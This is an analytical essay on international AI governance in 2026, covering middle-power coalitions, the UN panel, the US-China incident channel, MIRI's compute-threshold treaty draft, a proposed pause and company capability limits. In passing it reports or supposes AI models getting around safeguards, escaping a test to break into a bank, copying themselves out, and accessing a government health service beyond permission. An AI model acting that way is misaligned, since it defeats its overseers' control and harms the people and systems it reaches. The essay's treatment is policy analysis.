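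Members can also make it easy for the leading power to return. The trans-Pacific countries suspended provisions that they could restore if the United States came back, and the United States was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement within a month. An AI coalition could prepare definitions, inspection procedures and trained staff so that a later US administration would not have to start from nothing. But when AI is advancing quickly, a country could leave, train a much stronger model, and rejoin under a limit that preserved its lead. Re-entry should therefore depend on inspections of what the country did while it was out.

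Finally, members can bargain together. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that control of a bottleneck in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Brookings is more cautious. It thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea should make American dependence on their machines and memory chips more visible, but that using this dependence to apply pressure would bring on a confrontation.

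Both are mainly concerned with keeping access to AI, and for that purpose Brookings' advice seems sound. An unspoken threat may be enough to discourage another cut-off like the one in June, but it would be much less likely to make the United States accept a limit on its own training.

### Plans for the middle powers

The middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the larger EU members, which have substantial economies but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Most plans for an AI treaty give them a supporting role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China.

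Some opponents of superintelligence want the middle powers to start without either superpower. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. They hope that one superpower will eventually join to weaken the other, and that the last one outside will then have to follow.

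The population condition is hard to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. To meet the condition, they would need India or several other large developing countries to join, and these countries have so far been more interested in getting AI than in restricting it.

The plan tries to supply the material loss that a government would still feel if it ignored its reputation. There are serious objections to it:

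- **Washington can pick members off.** The members would promise to share the cost of retaliation, but the United States could offer one of them an exemption or threaten to withdraw its troops. Heavy penalties for deserting might help, though they would also put countries off joining.
- **It may come too late.** A government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might accept even total isolation for a year or two. The plan's supporters concede this.
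- **Self-defence could start a war.** International law permits force in response to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. The leading power also has nuclear weapons.

Governments have proposed something much milder. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warns of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included the leaders of Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which had left the landmine ban months earlier.

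Støre and Stubb suggested a global supervisory regime, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. An OpenAI executive told Hemmadi (2026) that Carney had compared a possible standards forum to the Financial Stability Board at the G7 summit in June. That board, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, makes recommendations that do not legally bind its members. It works fairly well because finance ministries and central banks, including the American ones, want stable banks. A similar body for AI could spread good practice, but it would do little to restrain a government that wanted to develop AI faster.

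Forethought, a research organisation, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks that democratic middle powers should help the United States in return for a share of the benefits. They would have leverage because the United States needs their help against China. This might protect the helpers if the United States kept the bargain. But it would also raise the leading power's expected gains from a race, which makes a limit harder to sustain, and the helpers would be relying on gratitude from a government that may no longer need them.

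Washington could object even to modest independent efforts. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. China has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined in July 2026. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell American partners they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The obvious target is the Chinese body, but the wording could also cover a middle-power agreement. Brookings also thinks Washington might respond to such a coalition by placing conditions on chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage members.

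### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue for governments. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. China and the EU backed the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

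Both have gone ahead. In its first report, in July, the UN scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio adds, in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel makes no policy recommendations because its chairs think these would politicise its evidence.

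The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. Despite its objection in February, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That is a poor sign for a strict agreement among the countries without frontier AI.

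Neither body can inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. The panel could still help a later agreement, because governments that accept the same account of an incident have less room to argue about whether a breach was serious. But the panel depends on evidence that others release, and the developers hold most of it.

South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the chairs also have to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance before a UN review that September. The chairs of the first dialogue, in Geneva, reported afterwards that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and form of any such governance. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly has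 not yet authorised a dialogue beyond May 2027.

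## Applying the tests to current talks and proposals

The US-China arrangements of 2026 would probably hold even if the leading power ignored its reputation, because they require it to do very little. The proposals that would slow AI development would require much more. Most would fail today because the US government does not seem to prefer mutual restraint to a race it expects to win.

Six questions are enough to judge any of these arrangements:

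1. Does the leading power gain more from mutual restraint than from a race?
2. Would others see a breach in time to respond?
3. Would they really carry out the response?
4. Would a breach also cost the leading power something else it wants?
5. What happens if it leaves openly?
6. Would it still comply if it did not care whether others trusted it?

An agreement can survive some bad answers, since a large enough loss in another field can make up for a weak interest in restraint.

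### What the two governments wrote

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first summit, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The White House announced afterwards that both presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and both governments have since used that phrase for their relations in general.

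China's commerce ministry said that China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that there was no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. That night the White House published a fact sheet confirming the dialogue and the line. The next day China published its own list of outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full.

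*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions together, and they differ slightly:

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
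| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not contain it. This difference is unlikely to cause a dispute while the two sides are only talking. It could matter a good deal in an agreement that sets limits, because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, and a government could claim that its less capable systems were not covered.

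In the Chinese list, the two armed forces also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries will speed up this work. A military line could be as useful as the AI one, since an AI system that broke into a power grid might look like an attack.

### What officials said in November

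In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. They are therefore best read as what Washington hoped to discuss.

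The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding about AI in military decisions. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but might be allowed under the second.

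The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention an understanding on military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on the right course*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's description, but Xi was stating a general aim for the two countries. The account also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

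Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration the same day. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, but not AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower than the 2026 one, but both governments put it in writing. The 2026 understanding is known only from one American official's description. If Washington and Beijing published matching statements of it, each could at least hold the other to the same promise.

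Trump's own position is unclear. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. He also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may be more willing to accept arrangements with China alone than rules made by many countries.

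The two presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for that round.

### Would anyone use the incident channel?

A government that cares nothing for its reputation could still have a selfish reason to report an AI accident. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. If Washington says nothing, there is a 10% chance that Beijing mistakes the break-in for an attack and retaliates, which would mean a loss of 50 units for the United States. Washington's expected loss is therefore 5. If it reports the accident, the chance of retaliation falls to 2%, but the report reveals information about a weakness in its models, a loss of 3. Its expected loss is then 1 + 3, or 4, so it reports.

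If the same model misbehaves inside an American laboratory and China has only a 1% chance of noticing and misreading it, silence has an expected loss of 0.5, while reporting brings a loss of at least 3. The channel would therefore probably carry news of accidents that the other side was going to notice anyway, and much less about near misses, which might teach the other side more about avoiding a disaster.

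Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A recent case shows how unclear the reporting threshold is. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This was a serious failure of control, but it did not involve Chinese systems or put China in immediate danger, so Washington might reasonably have thought that no report was required.

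The two sides could remove some of this doubt by agreeing on a few terms:

- a short list of reportable events, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's systems
- a deadline for the first alert, even if the facts are still uncertain
- named technical staff on duty at all hours
- the right to ask follow-up questions and get an answer.

A channel can also fail because one side refuses to answer. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test messages would help show whether the AI channel worked, but they could not make an angry government answer.

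The officials in charge may also be a problem. The Treasury Department has led the talks for the United States, and the first session took place inside trade talks. This arrangement helps get AI on the leaders' agenda, but it puts the subject in the hands of officials who do not run AI laboratories or armed forces, and disputes over tariffs could disrupt the AI talks.

The channel passes the sixth question mainly because it is shallow, so its survival is not evidence that the same two governments could keep to a limit on training.

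The understanding on military decisions would be harder to test. Outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program chose a target, and "involved" could mean that an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine's choice. But both leaders have their own strong reason to keep control of their weapons, so they will probably keep humans involved for as long as they think it makes them safer. That could change if AI became so much faster than people that waiting for a human meant losing a battle, and nothing in the understanding would then force either side to comply.

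### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

MIRI's draft of November 2025 is at the other extreme. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could continue safely, while leaving existing AI models in use. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under monitoring |
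| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The limits are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, using 37 billion of its weights for each piece. Training takes about six operations per piece for each weight used, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit.

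The rule on clusters is meant to make the rule on training enforceable. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of the permitted size could therefore do small experiments but would take years to break the ban. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and would probably be too small for satellites to identify.

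MIRI's team thinks the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that better algorithms could weaken it. At the slowest rate of progress described earlier, developers each year need only a third as much computation to get the same result. The ban's threshold would then have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year to stay equally strict. The draft lets its technical body revise the thresholds, though each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under the rules.

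If a country pursued superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the agreement, the members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and could go as far as sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. The threat would be fairly believable if the United States and China made it together against a smaller country, but much less so against either of them. China would probably respond to an American breach by restarting its own training long before it considered attacking data centres in the United States.

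The rule that a departing state must first disable its large clusters has a similar weakness, because it works best for countries the other members could force to comply. For the United States, it would mostly give the other members early warning, because a refusal to disable the chips would be obvious.

The draft does better on reputation because it assumes that the parties do not trust each other and relies on chip tracking, inspections and penalties instead. It has most difficulty with the first question. A president who believed that a race would probably end in human extinction would have every reason to sign, but one who expected to win the race would see a treaty that gave up most of the advantage of owning the world's largest supply of chips. MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

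### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, proposes a verified pause from 2035 to 2040 in its Plan A. The late start would help with verification because by then most data centres could have chips that securely record their own computing.

But cheating may also become easier by then. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today, and the computation required falls by two-thirds each year. After eight years, training the same model would take about 15 chips. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate for so long, and a model that counts as frontier AI today may be harmless by the standards of 2035. Even so, a pause that started then would have to cover many more places where someone could train a dangerous model, unless governments had restricted research or chips well before.

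Five years is also a long time to keep a growing number of chips idle. If Plan A's pause followed the same course as Gan's main example, it would fail after about 19 months, in 2036 or 2037. That date is a reason to plan for renewals and tighter monitoring, not a prediction. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would be about 1,000 times larger after five years, so a government that broke the agreement near the end could advance its AI extremely quickly. A five-year pause therefore needs a cap on new chips as well as on training.

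The United States would elect a president in November 2036, in the middle of the pause. The new president would take office in January 2037, around the time Gan's example becomes unstable. Negotiators might do better to schedule the hardest review before that election, while the government that signed the agreement was still responsible for it.

No one can say now whether the leading power would want the pause in 2035. A serious AI accident before then could make restraint more attractive to it, and so could a smaller lead, if its government came to think it might lose the race.

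### Limits set by the companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

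A limit of this kind needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, a model gives each correct next piece some probability p, and

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

If a model gives four correct words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity for models.

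Perplexity has an advantage over most tests of ability because it is based on prediction error, which developers already track throughout a training run. They could stop training when a model reached the limit instead of finding out later that the model had exceeded it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Practice can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer at the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this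 way.

A government, too, could easily game the test. If it altered a model to give every correct word half the probability the original gave it, the model's perplexity would double, from 4 to 8 in the example, and it would look much weaker. Inspectors would need to know that they were testing the real model.

Comparing models from different countries would also require care, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If one model splits a page into 50 pieces with a perplexity of 16 and another splits it into 100 pieces with a perplexity of 4, they have predicted the page equally well. Testers can correct for this by scoring predictions per character instead of per piece. They would also have to agree on secret test texts in English and Chinese, since a model scores misleadingly well on text it was trained on.

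Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. It could still be useful alongside a limit on total computation, including computation used for reinforcement learning, and tests for particular abilities. A developer would then have to get around several limits at once.

A more basic weakness of the proposal as a substitute for an international agreement is that the companies cannot bind their governments. If American developers stopped at a limit, Chinese developers might reach it in four to eight months, although they could take longer if they depended on copying American models. Washington might then press its own companies to continue. American competition law could be another obstacle, since it may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

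A company that broke its promise might lose staff or customers, so reputation has more force with companies than with a government that discounts it. But a company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept those losses. The proposal would be much stronger if Congress wrote the limits into law and China adopted matching ones. It could still be a valuable first step, because companies would learn which measures worked before governments had to rely on them.

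### Results of the tests

| | Does the leading power gain? | Can others see a breach in time? | Is the answer credible? | Is anything else at stake? | What happens on exit? | Does it hold without reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, a little | Only if the accident is visible | Yes: fewer alerts in return | Trade talks, loosely | Alerts stop | Yes, because it asks little |
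| Humans in military decisions | Probably | No | Weak | Nothing agreed | No known terms | While it also suits each side |
| MIRI draft | Not on current US views | Large sites yes, small ones often not | A Chinese restart yes, force hardly | Chip supplies | Chips disabled first, if the state obeys | Not with the current US government |
| Plan A pause | Unknown for 2035 | Probably, with secure chips | For about 19 months in Gan's example | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Perhaps for part of the pause |
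| Company limits | Some developers may | Not with perplexity alone | Yes: rivals resume | Staff and customers | Companies can leave | No, without a law |

### What should the two governments seek?

American experts disagree about how much to ask for. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. His proposal is close to what Bessent put on the US agenda. Such exchanges would be easy to sustain because a better safety test is useful to the country that receives it, whatever the other side does later. However, some tests cannot be shared safely. A method for testing whether a model can design a biological weapon may also show someone how to get that design from the model.

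Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours talks on a few specific subjects while the United States keeps up pressure on China, mainly through chip controls. If the controls widened the American lead in computing power, they could give Washington more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. But they would also make a race more attractive to the United States and an American breakout more dangerous for China. Beijing could also use its rare earths to put pressure on the United States. McGuire's approach seems better suited to getting China to negotiate than to keeping the United States in an agreement.

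The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favors talking to China without signing commitments. This gives up less than it seems to, because a signature adds less when the leading power does not mind breaking its word. It would also avoid a fight in the Senate, where the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the Shenzhen meeting with Xi and Putin a betrayal. But reciprocity requires a shared idea of what counts as a breach. If the two governments have not written down a limit on training, each may believe that the other has exceeded it. They could solve this by publishing identical unilateral rules, which would give each a clear standard without a treaty.

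The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants to pace the frontier, meaning that AI would keep advancing but more slowly. This should be easier for a leading power to accept than a pause, because it can stay ahead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both slow to half speed. China would then take twelve months instead of six to reach the current American level, and both countries would have more time to work on safety. But inspectors would find it harder to check that research is going at half speed than that no banned training run has happened, so a pace limit would probably have to be a series of compute limits, each with a date.

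Chinese officials publicly ask for something broader. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should jointly discuss rules and standards that could apply globally (People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue meant China was moving towards the American approach, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should remain the main channel. He described talks with Washington as an important way to support that work and as part of a stable relationship (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

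Trump has rejected global regulation, so the United States and China are unlikely to agree on limits at the UN soon. They could still use their bilateral dialogue to settle definitions and test procedures, and offer them to other countries later. This would not require China to give up its preference for the UN or the United States to accept an international regulator first.

Of these approaches, technical exchange is the most likely to survive the current US government's indifference to its reputation. It would be more useful if the two sides worked on problems they would have to solve for a later limit, such as how to count the computation in a training run or how to confirm that a tested model is the one in use. Their experts could do that work before either president decides whether he wants a limit.
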